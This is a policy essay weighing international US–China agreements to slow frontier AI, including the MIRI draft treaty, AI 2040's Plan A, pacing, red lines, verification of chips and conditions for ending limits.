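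If 16 times the computing power adds 13 months to a lead, each doubling adds a little over three. American companies could then give up half their computing power and lose only about three months of their lead. This assumes that past trends hold, which they might not if AI models begin to improve their successors much faster.

Washington has no agreed lead at which it would feel safe slowing down, and nobody Qian asked there had a clear answer to how far ahead was far enough. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that stricter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. But if a bigger lead always seems safer, the United States could spend years preparing to slow down without ever doing so.

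### Which governments an agreement needs

An agreement would need both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up with today's American frontier in about six months. If both stopped and nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The two countries could therefore start an agreement on their own, but it would not last long unless others joined.

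The next governments to bring in are those of Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. With them, an agreement would cover six governments, about four-fifths of existing AI computing power and nearly all production of new advanced chips. Taiwan is an awkward case because Beijing claims the island and would not sign a treaty with it as a state. The IAEA offers a precedent for getting around this. It inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under an arrangement that involves the United States, although Taiwan is not a member.

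Other countries matter because they have, or could soon have, computing power or expertise. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have money and energy for very large data centres. Malaysia already hosts many of the data centres that Chinese companies rent. The United Kingdom is home to Google DeepMind and a government institute that tests frontier models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, found a leading Chinese model significantly weaker at hacking than the newest frontier models. The European Union has the French developer Mistral and a market that most AI companies want to sell to.

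The remaining countries matter more over time because training methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A country with a hundredth of the computing power that a current frontier model required could build an equally capable model after a little over four years at the slow rate, or just over one year at the fast rate. Restricting research in member states would slow this improvement, but nobody knows by how much.

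Expanding the agreement gradually also gives outsiders time to stockpile chips, which Barnett warns states might do if they expect a future ban. A few holdouts might give in to pressure, but enough hidden chips could make the rules unenforceable. The founding members would therefore do well to stop sales of advanced chips to outsiders on the day they announce a deal.

### Companies, armed forces and open models

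Companies can't sign a treaty, so each government would have to bind its own. The American government could cover most frontier development by regulating a few developers and cloud companies. A cloud company can refuse to rent a large block of chips for a banned training run, whoever the customer is. It might not lose much business, because frontier developers still use less than half of the world's AI computing power.

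China's government would have many more developers to supervise, though few of them can afford a frontier training run. It would also need help from countries where Chinese companies rent chips. The United States already requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. Under an agreement, these countries could apply the same rule to American and Chinese customers.

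Armed forces may resist an agreement even though they belong to the governments that would sign it. They can claim that a secret data centre is essential to national security, and their civilian leaders may find it hard to disagree. If an agreement exempts all military projects, a government could move banned work to its defence ministry.

Developers of *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, are another difficulty. Most Chinese companies release their best models this way. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Any country with enough chips to run them can therefore have nearly the best AI without joining an agreement. Nobody can recall a model after release, so if an agreement restricted training but let members publish models they had already built, those models would still help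 outsiders advance.

Companies with little revenue also release their models openly to win users around the world. American officials want to copy this strategy. The Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying that the United States needs more open models to counter China's. Neither government could easily give up open release unless the other did too.

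### Two countries first, or everyone at once

A small group of countries can reach an agreement quickly. In July 1963, after years of unsuccessful talks, American, British and Soviet negotiators took less than two weeks to agree on a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. More than 100 countries had signed it by the time it came into force that October. But France and China refused to join, and China continued testing in the atmosphere until 1980.

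Negotiations open to everyone take much longer. The UN conference on the law of the sea began in 1973 and finished its treaty in 1982, which came into force in 1994. The United States has still not joined. If frontier AI keeps improving at close to its present rate, a nine-year negotiation would end long after the danger it was meant to prevent had arrived.

A deal between two powers may seem unfair to other countries. An AI disaster could kill people in countries that build no frontier AI and had no say in the risks. A slowdown could also hurt these countries by delaying new medicines and economic growth. The government of a country with few doctors might reasonably want faster progress than the United States or China does, or insist on compensation for waiting.

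Countries outside the agreement might also suspect that it is a cartel. If the United States and China kept their existing models and barred everyone from training new ones of equal strength, other countries would see the same division that many resent in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agreement could respond to this concern by limiting the leaders first and giving other members a vote on loosening the limits. Scher and colleagues propose starting with a council of the United States and China, which could admit others later but would stay small so that it can act quickly.

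A UN process could run alongside the smaller negotiation, letting other governments state their demands without being able to block a deal. But competing alliances could form instead. The Associated Press reports that China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 founding members, including Russia and Pakistan. The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which works with countries such as Japan, the United Kingdom and Australia on AI supply chains. Both groups could help bring other states into an agreement once China and the United States had made one, but until then they give those states a reason to choose sides.

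### What the leaders could offer each other

The most valuable thing the United States and China can offer each other is restraint that the other can check. China may want more, since a deal that froze today's positions would leave it behind. The obvious addition is access to better chips, which is what the United States least wants to give. A possible compromise would let China buy chips for monitored data centres that run existing models but do not train new ones. China would gain economically, but it would have to trust the United States not to cut off the supply later, and the United States would need confidence that the monitoring worked.

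The United States could also go first. The Associated Press reports that before the September summit, a social media account linked to Chinese state media wrote that substantive talks could begin only after Washington showed that its own companies had to follow safety rules. If ChinaTalk is right about how much Chinese companies depend on American advances, the United States would lose little of its lead by taking a modest first step. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, rejects any such bargain, arguing that China has already refused to slow down and that nobody could verify its promises.

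### Sharing access and profits

Countries that could not build frontier AI anyway may join in return for using it. Scher and colleagues suggest offering them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made a similar offer of help with civilian nuclear power. But sharing nuclear technology carried a risk. India, which never joined the treaty, used a research reactor supplied by Canada to make the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974.

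AI is easier to share safely because a country can use a model over the internet without having its weights or the chips that run it. But the provider can switch the service off, so it is risky for a hospital system or a national economy to depend on it. A government might prefer a slightly weaker open model that nobody can take away. An offer of access would be more attractive if it included monitored data centres on the country's own territory and a guaranteed share of their capacity.

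Profit sharing could benefit people in countries that have little use for more chips. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposed that AI companies promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. In its example, a company would pay 1% of annual profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that. The promise has a low expected cost while such profits seem unlikely, and it may earn a company goodwill.

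World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so payments would begin once a company's annual profits reached $120 billion. Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate is well below that, and its profit is lower still. A company with profits of $2.4 trillion would pay about $250 billion, only a tenth of what it earned.

This would do little to slow a race. In the earlier example of two developers, going fast was the better choice, whatever the rival did, if the winner kept more than about two-thirds of the prize. Here the winner would keep nine-tenths. Larger payments would not help much either if they went to the world at large. The 60/40 split in that example worked because the losing developer got the 40. If the 40 went to outsiders instead, every payoff in the original game would shrink by the same proportion and both developers would still go fast.

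A windfall clause is therefore better suited to winning the support of countries outside the race. But those countries would have to believe that companies would pay, and a company rich enough to owe the money might also be powerful enough to avoid paying it. O'Keefe and colleagues propose a legally binding contract, signed before anyone knows who will win. Governments could strengthen it by putting the same rates into tax law, but one country's tax law can't guarantee money to another.

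### Market access and sanctions

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify countries instead of individual companies. A country would pass if its laws and regulators met common safety standards. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made using AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries AI chips. Aviation works similarly. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country supervises its airlines badly, those airlines cannot open new routes to the United States.

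The threat would be powerful if the United States and China both backed it, because together they account for more than two-fifths of the world economy. It would be much weaker against either of them, because few governments would stop buying Chinese goods or American software for the sake of AI standards. Certification therefore seems more useful for enlarging an agreement than for starting one.

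It would also be hard to enforce at the border, because a customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used a banned model to design a car part. Members could instead concentrate on chips and cloud services, which come from fewer suppliers. Trager and colleagues limited their proposal to civilian AI to make it easier for states to accept, but this leaves the military incentive largely untouched.

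Sanctions on a wider range of trade would be harsher, but Iran and North Korea continued their nuclear work under heavy sanctions, and a government that thinks AI vital to its survival might do the same. An embargo on chips has a better chance of working because it also takes away the means to develop AI. Smuggling limits its effect, however. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025, despite US efforts to stop them, and a state needs only a fraction of that for one large training run. Fewer chips would get through an embargo that China helped to enforce, because China would no longer be the main customer for smuggled chips.

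### A joint laboratory

States could also pool their work. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a single international laboratory to develop the most advanced AI. Its members would ban such work everywhere else and share the benefits. If a joint laboratory is the only one at the frontier, it has no rival to beat and can take as long as it needs.

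Joining would appeal to governments that are behind because it would give them access to work they could not do alone. The United States, however, would have to give China, its main rival, a share in its most valuable technology. Chinese and American scientists would learn each other's methods, and either government could then leave and use them at home. Spreading the data centres among several countries, as Oppenheimer's group proposed for atomic plants, would protect the chips, but someone could still copy the model's weights and take them away.

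A monopoly would also give great power to whoever ran it. Supporters can answer that a company or a single government would otherwise have that power with less supervision. A more modest laboratory could study only safety and leave frontier training to others. It would give away fewer secrets, but its members would have less reason to stop racing.

### The threat of sabotage

States may also hold back for fear of their rivals. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that any state trying to gain dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. It calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival could start with spying, move on to cyberattacks that ruin a training run, and bomb the data centre as a last resort. The paper argues that major powers already have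 these means, so the threat does not depend on a treaty or on trust.

The threat of sabotage deters a state only if it expects to lose more from an attack than it would gain by racing. Suppose a secret project would put a country four months ahead, and an attack would set it back six. If the rival is sure to notice, the project isn't worth starting. If the chance of detection is only half, the expected setback is three months and the country may take the risk. A developer could make sabotage less likely to succeed by spreading the work across several hidden sites or by moving too fast for anyone to react. Each side would also have to guess when the other's ordinary progress had become a bid for dominance, and a wrong guess could start a war between nuclear powers.

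Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest making the threat of sabotage more stable by telling rivals which actions would provoke which response, and by building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. An agreement could make it more stable still by stating exactly what each side may build and letting the other check, so that neither had to guess. Sabotage would then be the penalty for a serious violation, but a government would still have to decide whether stopping a training run was worth the risk of retaliation.

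## What the draft agreements would require

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, is the most detailed proposal for what each country may build. They propose a halt that could last decades. They concede that governments lack the will to sign it today, but wrote out its articles so that a text would be ready if that changed.

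### A halt led by the United States and China

Under the draft, members would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would check that the code used only permitted methods. Anyone could carry out smaller runs freely. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

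Companies have already completed training runs larger than the ban would allow. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit by mid-2025. People could keep using these models, but nobody could use more than 10^23 FLOP to train them further. Without that rule, a company could keep improving a model it had finished just before the treaty took effect.

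A limit on chips would help enforce the limit on training. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared site open to inspectors. At full speed, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring would be too slow to break the ban easily. Governments would have 120 days to find the larger clusters and bring them into declared sites. They would then have to update their registers every 90 days and get permission to move or destroy chips.

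The draft would also restrict research, despite describing this as "normally a bad idea", because the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, after four years a legal training run of 10^24 FLOP could produce a model as capable as one that takes about 8 × 10^25 today. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold on its own. Members would therefore ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. They could make exceptions for specialised work such as self-driving cars and medical technology, and some of these projects could exceed the training limit under supervision.

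The United States and China would run the agreement through a council that decides by consensus, and either country could veto the decisions of a technical body beneath the council. The head of that body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. If Washington concluded that smaller models had become dangerous and Beijing disagreed, a stricter emergency limit would last only 30 days.

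Members would start with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment against countries outside the agreement, then move to sanctions, and finally disrupt a dangerous project directly. The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could prove that an unfinished model would reach that level, so the draft presumes that any unauthorised training above the limits is an attempt to build it. This presumption makes it easier for members to act in time, but they could also attack a project that posed no such danger.

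Scher and colleagues suggest starting in stages, with transparency and confidence-building measures first. Arms control has usually developed this way, and early steps need less political support. But a slow start could leave too little time to put the treaty in place. Scher and colleagues also warn that chips are spreading and that a late halt would be much harder to enforce. Once someone has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe just by running, governments have to control inference as well as training.

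Companies could still sell the models they had when the treaty took effect. They could also build specialised products and improve results through better prompting, which the draft does not count as training. No company could win customers by being first with a much stronger general model, so the main commercial incentive to race would disappear. Much of the growth that investors have paid for would disappear too. Anthropic might have to renegotiate the $450 billion it owes under cloud contracts, and Scher and colleagues accept that a halt would hurt industry and financial markets.

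The limits make no exception for armed forces. An army could keep using existing models, including in weapons, but its government could not secretly train a better one for it. Generals may object more to the rule on chips, because they would have to run most of their AI at sites that foreign inspectors can visit.

### Plan A: slower progress in the open

*AI 2040*, known as Plan A and published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is a year-by-year story of what its authors would like to happen. In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence until 2040. The AI Futures Project says it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The plan is to use the extra time to develop AI further. Thomas Larsen, one of the authors, told Axios for its article *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

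According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country would first declare its computing power, and the whole world would stop training new models while governments negotiate. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the plan, says the two governments would then take joint control of the supply of new chips and move existing ones to data centres that both can audit. In the early 2030s, companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba would start training again under a ceiling on capability, which both countries would raise at the same time.

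In the mid-2030s the ceiling stops rising, at about the level of the best human experts. Companies then run vast numbers of these AIs in sealed data centres to research how to make superintelligence safe. Around 2040, if people have become very confident that the AIs share human interests, governments give them final control over matters such as nuclear weapons, while humans keep making everyday policy. Superintelligence follows soon after. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, project leader Daniel Kokotajlo adds that the pause can continue indefinitely if the safety problem is still unsolved.

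Plan A would require companies to publish how they design and train their models and how they try to make them safe, which is almost the opposite of Scher and colleagues' research ban. The data centres that serve customers would stay private. The Croatian news site tportal reports that companies would also have to give the public access to advanced models they now use only internally (*Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*). Kokotajlo expects companies to dislike this.

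Requiring companies to publish their algorithmic advances is meant to weaken the commercial incentive to race. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely favourable review on LessWrong, quotes the plan's argument that better algorithms are a company's main protection from competitors, so a company that must share them gains little by racing to find them. In Gan's model, too, companies slowed to the coordinated pace if they all published every advance immediately. A company that finds an advance might still profit from a head start of a few weeks, or publish too little for others to repeat the work. Companies could keep selling models up to the ceiling and compete on price and service, but today's leaders would probably lose market share.

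Publication also helps anyone with hidden chips. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. If China hid the other 1.5% of its present stock, it would have about 42,000 H100-equivalents, which is within Barnett's range for training one frontier model. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project of this relative size would still need more than a decade to set off runaway progress, because that takes far more computing power than a single training run. But if someone published a method that made dangerous AI possible on a few ordinary machines, controlling large data centres would no longer help. The plan is meant to reduce this risk by steering companies towards bigger training runs instead of new methods.

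The world also keeps building chips under Plan A. The review quotes a limit of 5 billion H100-equivalents for the United States in 2032, about 250 times what the whole world has now. If the deal then collapsed, the race would restart with far more computing power and could move much faster. The plan therefore makes new chips easy to destroy. Each country could hold switches that disable the other's new data centres, or the two could build them in third countries, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. This resembles the threat of sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy*, except that the countries would agree on the means in advance.

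Scher and colleagues considered a stricter agreement that would dismantle existing chips and the factories that make them. A country might then need a decade or more to rebuild before it could race to develop AI. They decided against this because people would also lose the use of today's AI.

Plan A would end secret frontier research, which is the most likely source of a sudden military advantage. An army could presumably still use models up to the ceiling like any other customer, but so could its enemies. A country would sacrifice more by letting a rival switch off data centres that its economy, and perhaps its defence, had come to depend on.

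Growth could also upset the military balance. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's review, the American and Chinese economies start out equal, but the American economy grows 150% a year and China's grows 100%. After ten years, the American economy would be about nine times the size of China's. The plan therefore limits how fast each country may add robots and computing power. The review expects this to be the hardest part to negotiate. A per-person limit would reduce China's lead in robots, and the United States would object to a limit based on how many robots each country already had.

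*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, objects that the plan has no procedure for making decisions. The plan needs one because someone must judge when it is safe to raise the ceiling. In a reply to the essay, one of the plan's defenders argues that open research and governments' threat to each other's chips would be an improvement even if governments settled everything else case by case, and invites critics to propose something better. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a more sympathetic account, treats openness as the main way governments would arrive at rules. Openness could show everyone that a model is dangerous, but it would not settle what happens if China wants to raise the ceiling and the United States refuses.

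Semafor's *View* compares the plan to a fairy tale in which leaders set aside politics, self-interest and greed. That idealism is partly deliberate, because the story assumes that the United States makes only good decisions while other countries pursue their own interests. It can therefore show that a wise American government would have a course of action, but not that such a government is likely. Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it happening at 5% to 20%, and Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it happens.

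### Pacing or a short list of bans

Less ambitious agreements could leave out the halt. A month after publishing Plan A, the AI Futures Project suggested that the United States might start by pacing AI development at home and then try to extend the pacing abroad. In his interview, Kokotajlo mentions a possible rule that would have a company use 80% of its computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research and development. Amodei's plan to pace the frontier would start with outside evaluators instead.

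The United States would probably prefer to limit research to a share of each developer's computing power, while China would probably prefer an absolute cap. American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, according to IFP. If every developer could use 20% of its computing power for research, Americans would still have 16 times as much for research. An absolute cap would treat both countries alike once both had enough chips to reach it.

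*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, describes a narrower kind of pacing that would begin only if necessary. Governments would first decide at what point automating AI research was likely to cause severe risks. If companies passed that point, governments would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading existing AI faster. Fist and colleagues are not certain that even this would do more good than harm, partly because governments might regulate badly. They still recommend preparing now, because governments could not improvise such a system in a crisis.

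Under pacing, companies and armed forces could still expect better models, but later. This leaves them some reason to race, because whoever is ahead when the limit rises can keep the lead.

An agreement on *red lines* would instead forbid a few uses or behaviours of AI. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025 with more than 200 prominent supporters, asked governments to agree on such bans by the end of 2026. They have not done so. It left governments to decide what to ban, but its examples included letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, using AI for mass surveillance, and building systems that can copy themselves without human control.

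Companies would lose little revenue from a ban on a particular use, because they could sell the same model for everything else. Armed forces would give up the listed uses but could still seek the strongest AI for planning, intelligence and cyberattacks. Such bans would barely reduce the commercial and military pressure to build stronger AI. A ban on a dangerous ability could restrict much more. It might, for example, require companies to show that their current model cannot copy itself before they train a stronger one. If they had no reliable way to show this, they would have to stop training stronger models.

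The next table compares the four kinds of agreement.

| | What members give up | What companies may sell | What armed forces keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Existing models and specialised AI | Existing models |
| Plan A | Secret research and models above a shared ceiling | Models up to the ceiling | Models up to the ceiling |
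| Pacing | Some speed | Better models, but later | Better models, but later |
| Red lines | Listed uses and behaviours | Almost everything else | Every use not on the list |

### How an agreement would end

A government may hesitate to accept limits if it cannot see how they will end. Finke examined this problem for an agreement between China and the members of NATO that caps training compute. None of the earlier treaties in the study defines a success that would end the treaty. They mainly set out how a member can leave. Finke graded possible conditions for relaxing the limits on whether they track the real danger, whether everyone can tell when they have been met, how much freedom they leave governments, and whether past treaties offer a precedent. The table gives the grades on the first three criteria and a way to abuse each condition.

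| Condition for loosening the limits | Tracks the danger | Easy to verify | Leaves governments free | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of years has passed | Low | High | Medium | Prepare to race on the day the term ends |
| A member withdraws after an extraordinary event | Low | Low | High | Use a minor event as an excuse |
| Experts find enough progress on safety | High | Medium | Medium | Work towards the test instead of real safety |
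| AI has caused no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Cause an incident to keep the limits in place |
| Countries have set up a joint AI project | Medium | High | Low | Refuse to join the project |

A fixed term is simple and has many precedents. But if companies expect the limits to end, they could spend the last year of the agreement preparing for a faster race, with a burst of training as soon as the limits expire. Lobbyists would also know when to press governments not to renew it.

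Expert judgement comes closest to measuring the danger itself. Governments could ask a council of experts how likely a catastrophe would be without the agreement, but they might reject the answer, because one government may care most about unemployment and another about losing control of AI. A council could instead judge narrower questions, such as whether researchers can prove mathematically that a system will not produce harmful output, or can fully explain its behaviour from its internal workings. Companies would then have a strong financial reason to pass the test, even if passing did not mean that their models were safe.

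Finke gives an example of a misleading test result. Testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If the first result had been enough to loosen the limits, governments would have loosened them too soon.

A record without incidents seems more practical, since organisations already count incidents. One database listed 370 incidents for 2025 and attributed 211 to malicious actors. That share suggests someone could easily manufacture incidents to keep the agreement in force. Even an honest record would reveal little about how dangerous stronger models would be, because the agreement would have prevented anyone from building them.

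Most arms control treaties let a member leave if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. Finke thinks the most likely such event for AI would be a country outside the agreement getting enough chips to catch up and starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest large data centre so far took about four months to build, so Finke recommends four months' notice, which would free members in time to stay ahead. In a study of 86 agreements, only 28% of notice periods were four months or less. But a member that just wanted to race could use the same data centre as an excuse. Other governments could dispute the claim, as many dispute North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they couldn't stop the member from leaving.

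Even if a treaty had no withdrawal clause, international law would allow a state to leave if circumstances changed in a fundamental and unforeseen way. A sudden challenge from a non-member might qualify.

Finke proposes a five-year agreement that creates an organisation to work out the conditions for relaxing its limits. If members cannot agree on those conditions by the end, they can extend the agreement by two years or let it end. This would give researchers time to learn what safe development requires, but a member that wanted the limits gone could reject every condition and then refuse the extension. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the limits stay in place unless the council agrees to change them, so either superpower could prolong the halt after the danger had passed, perhaps because it feared falling behind once training resumed. Negotiators would have to decide whether it is worse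 to end the limits too early or keep them too long. If losing control of AI could kill everyone, it makes sense for the limits to stay in place during a deadlock, although fewer governments might then be willing to sign.

Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for ending their proposed halt, including several years of success in solving safety problems, expert consensus that the methods would work on a superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Governments could add conditions about unemployment or concentrated power. Each addition might reassure some members, but it would also make a permanent halt more likely.

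### What the world would lose by waiting

A halt would delay new medicines, cheaper goods and scientific discoveries. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that nobody accepts a 10% risk of extinction in any other field. This comparison is incomplete because the case for a halt depends on how much it would reduce the risk.

Suppose ten years of waiting cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%. With about 8.2 billion people alive, that would save 410 million lives on average. To save as many over the same decade, faster AI would have to prevent 41 million deaths a year, about two-thirds of all deaths in the world. If waiting cut the risk by only half a percentage point, faster AI would need to prevent 4.1 million deaths a year, which is much more plausible. This comparison leaves out the benefits of AI other than longer lives, and it leaves out future generations, who would never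 exist if humanity went extinct. People who disagree about a halt may therefore value the same things and differ mainly on whether the extra time would make AI safer.

Existing models would reduce the loss from halting AI development. Semafor argues that today's AI could support years of innovation and growth if development stopped now, once there are enough data centres to run it. Kokotajlo expects that even AI frozen at its present level would change the world over 20 years about as much as the internet did. It is hard to estimate how far such changes would make up for delays in medicine, since better models might find treatments that current ones cannot.

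Plan A claims a stronger answer, because people would still get rich during its slowdown. In its scenario, the American economy grows by about 85% a year in the early 2030s, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have paid jobs while the rest live well on a share of the proceeds. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, finds the economic argument unconvincing and doubts policy recommendations that depend on it. Even the sympathetic LessWrong reviewer expects growth of only 30% to 60% a year. If growth were much lower than in the scenario, Plan A would have less wealth to win support with, but waiting would also forgo less wealth than its supporters suppose.

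Astral Codex Ten argues that the longer a deal lasts, the more likely it is to collapse, and the more time secret projects have to succeed. Nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could also happen before the world has safe AI that might protect it. This is why Plan A aims for 2040 instead of a halt of many decades. Scher and colleagues reply that safety may be too hard to achieve in a few years. They also doubt that companies can rely on AI to do the safety research, because early human-level models may not be good enough, and more capable ones may be dangerous before the research is finished. Plan A depends on human-level AIs for this research, so the two groups disagree about whether people can control such AIs well enough to use them.

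### Power, research and the American lead

A treaty that brings nearly all large chip clusters under government supervision could help a dictator, because officials would know where the chips were, which companies could use them and which researchers had the skills to build advanced AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger but think the present course is worse, since between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards. Their comparison depends on superintelligence being near. If it is many decades away, governments would hold the new powers for a long time without preventing anything. A council of only the United States and China would also leave most countries with no control over how the two used those powers.

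Plan A would spread AI among many companies and countries, and each government would regulate its own firms. This would better protect against a single owner of AI, but the two leading powers would still set the upper limit on its development.

Restricting research raises a similar problem, because the same mathematics can improve a medical model and a general one, and officials would have to decide which a researcher was really working on. Scher and colleagues hope to keep the restrictions narrow, since only some thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier methods, and the history of nuclear secrecy shows that governments can restrict publication in a field. Plan A describes a near-total ban on AI research, called Plan S, as its most promising alternative. It expects the ban to slow progress at least tenfold as such work becomes taboo, much like human cloning. The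 reviewer in *Plan A by AI 2040* doubts that a taboo would be enough and expects enforcement to need massive surveillance, with constant disputes about what counts as forbidden work. Scientists would also have more reason to break this taboo than the one on cloning, because better AI would be useful in almost every field.

Many American officials would object most to losing their country's lead. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would give it up. Under a halt, the United States could no longer use its greater computing power to pull further ahead, though Chinese models would not become equal immediately. Under Plan A, American methods would be published so that other countries could catch up. Its supporters think China would agree because it is losing the race, and the United States would agree because it could not control the technology while the race continued. Fist and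 colleagues instead want to extend the lead, to gain time for managing risks and to bargain from a stronger position. That could help if Washington did then bargain, but China could reasonably see a growing lead as a reason not to trust the offer.

### Resilience instead of limits

Some critics, including the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, would put more effort into helping society withstand AI than into restraining it. The three expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They recommend reforming institutions and investing in resilience, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI risks.

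In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that attempts to keep powerful AI in few hands can make society more fragile, because a failure by any one of those few then affects everyone. A treaty that concentrates chips in declared sites faces the same objection. Making society more resilient also has a practical advantage, because a country can repair its software, prepare for pandemics and improve its public institutions without asking China or anyone else to do the same.

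Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks are much cheaper to carry out than to stop, and give biological weapons as a possible example. Even effective defences may come too late. People might eventually secure every important computer system against AI, but attackers could have capable models before then. Resilience would help least if an AI escaped human control and could adapt to each new defence.

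The disagreement is therefore largely about how quickly AI will take effect. If organisations need years to put AI to use, governments have time to notice harm and respond to it, and a halt would sacrifice a great deal for little extra safety. That slowness offers less protection if AI can improve itself and act through computer systems without waiting for those organisations. Fist and colleagues would prepare for both possibilities by funding resilience and the technology needed to verify an agreement. This would be useful even if no government ever used the agreement, but until one did, companies and armed forces would have as much reason to race as before.

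## Whether compliance could be checked

Inspectors could confirm today that a data centre is switched off. They could not yet confirm that a working data centre is only running existing models and not training a new one, unless its owner let them see more than most would allow. David Sacks's objection to a deal with China, that nobody could verify its promises, therefore holds for only some promises.

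In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe a system in which countries would declare their large groups of AI chips and what those chips are doing. Inspectors would then have to check both that the declared work follows the rules and that nobody is doing a lot of undeclared work, in either a known or a hidden data centre. They consider only projects that use thousands of chips for months, and conclude that states could eventually become confident of compliance by using six largely independent kinds of evidence. Three would come from security features inside chips, taps on the connections between chips, and sensors for such things as power use. The other three would come from whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Engineers have yet to build or stress-test much of the technology, but the methods that rely on people need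 little preparation.

If each of the six methods has a 40% chance of exposing a violation and they fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6^6, or about 95%. With only the three methods that rely on people, the chance is 78%. These figures would be too high if a government hid a project inside its armed forces, because the government might defeat several methods at once.

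### Counting and locating the chips

According to the United Nations (2025), computing power is one of the most promising things to check because frontier AI requires it. New chips are the easiest to count because few factories make them. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that under Plan A, those factories and their customers would register with governments and accept inspections, and customers would need permission to resell chips. Manufacturers already keep sales records, but no international body checks them. A full count would also require inspectors in Chinese factories, such as those of SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer.

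Astral Codex Ten compares these rules to American controls on medicines such as Xanax, whose makers and sellers also register and accept inspections, and guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few percent. The comparison works well for registration but less well for another of Plan A's rules, which would eventually let either China or the United States halt the chips remotely, since pharmacies don't have to give a foreign government that power.

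Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Most sit in very large data centres, and investigators could trace many of the others through customer records. But Barnett points out that smuggled chips often have no such records. Plan A expects inspectors to miss 1.5% of existing chips, or about 300,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. Epoch AI's lowest estimate for chips smuggled into China alone is almost as high, so Plan A's figure probably assumes that Chinese authorities would help find them.

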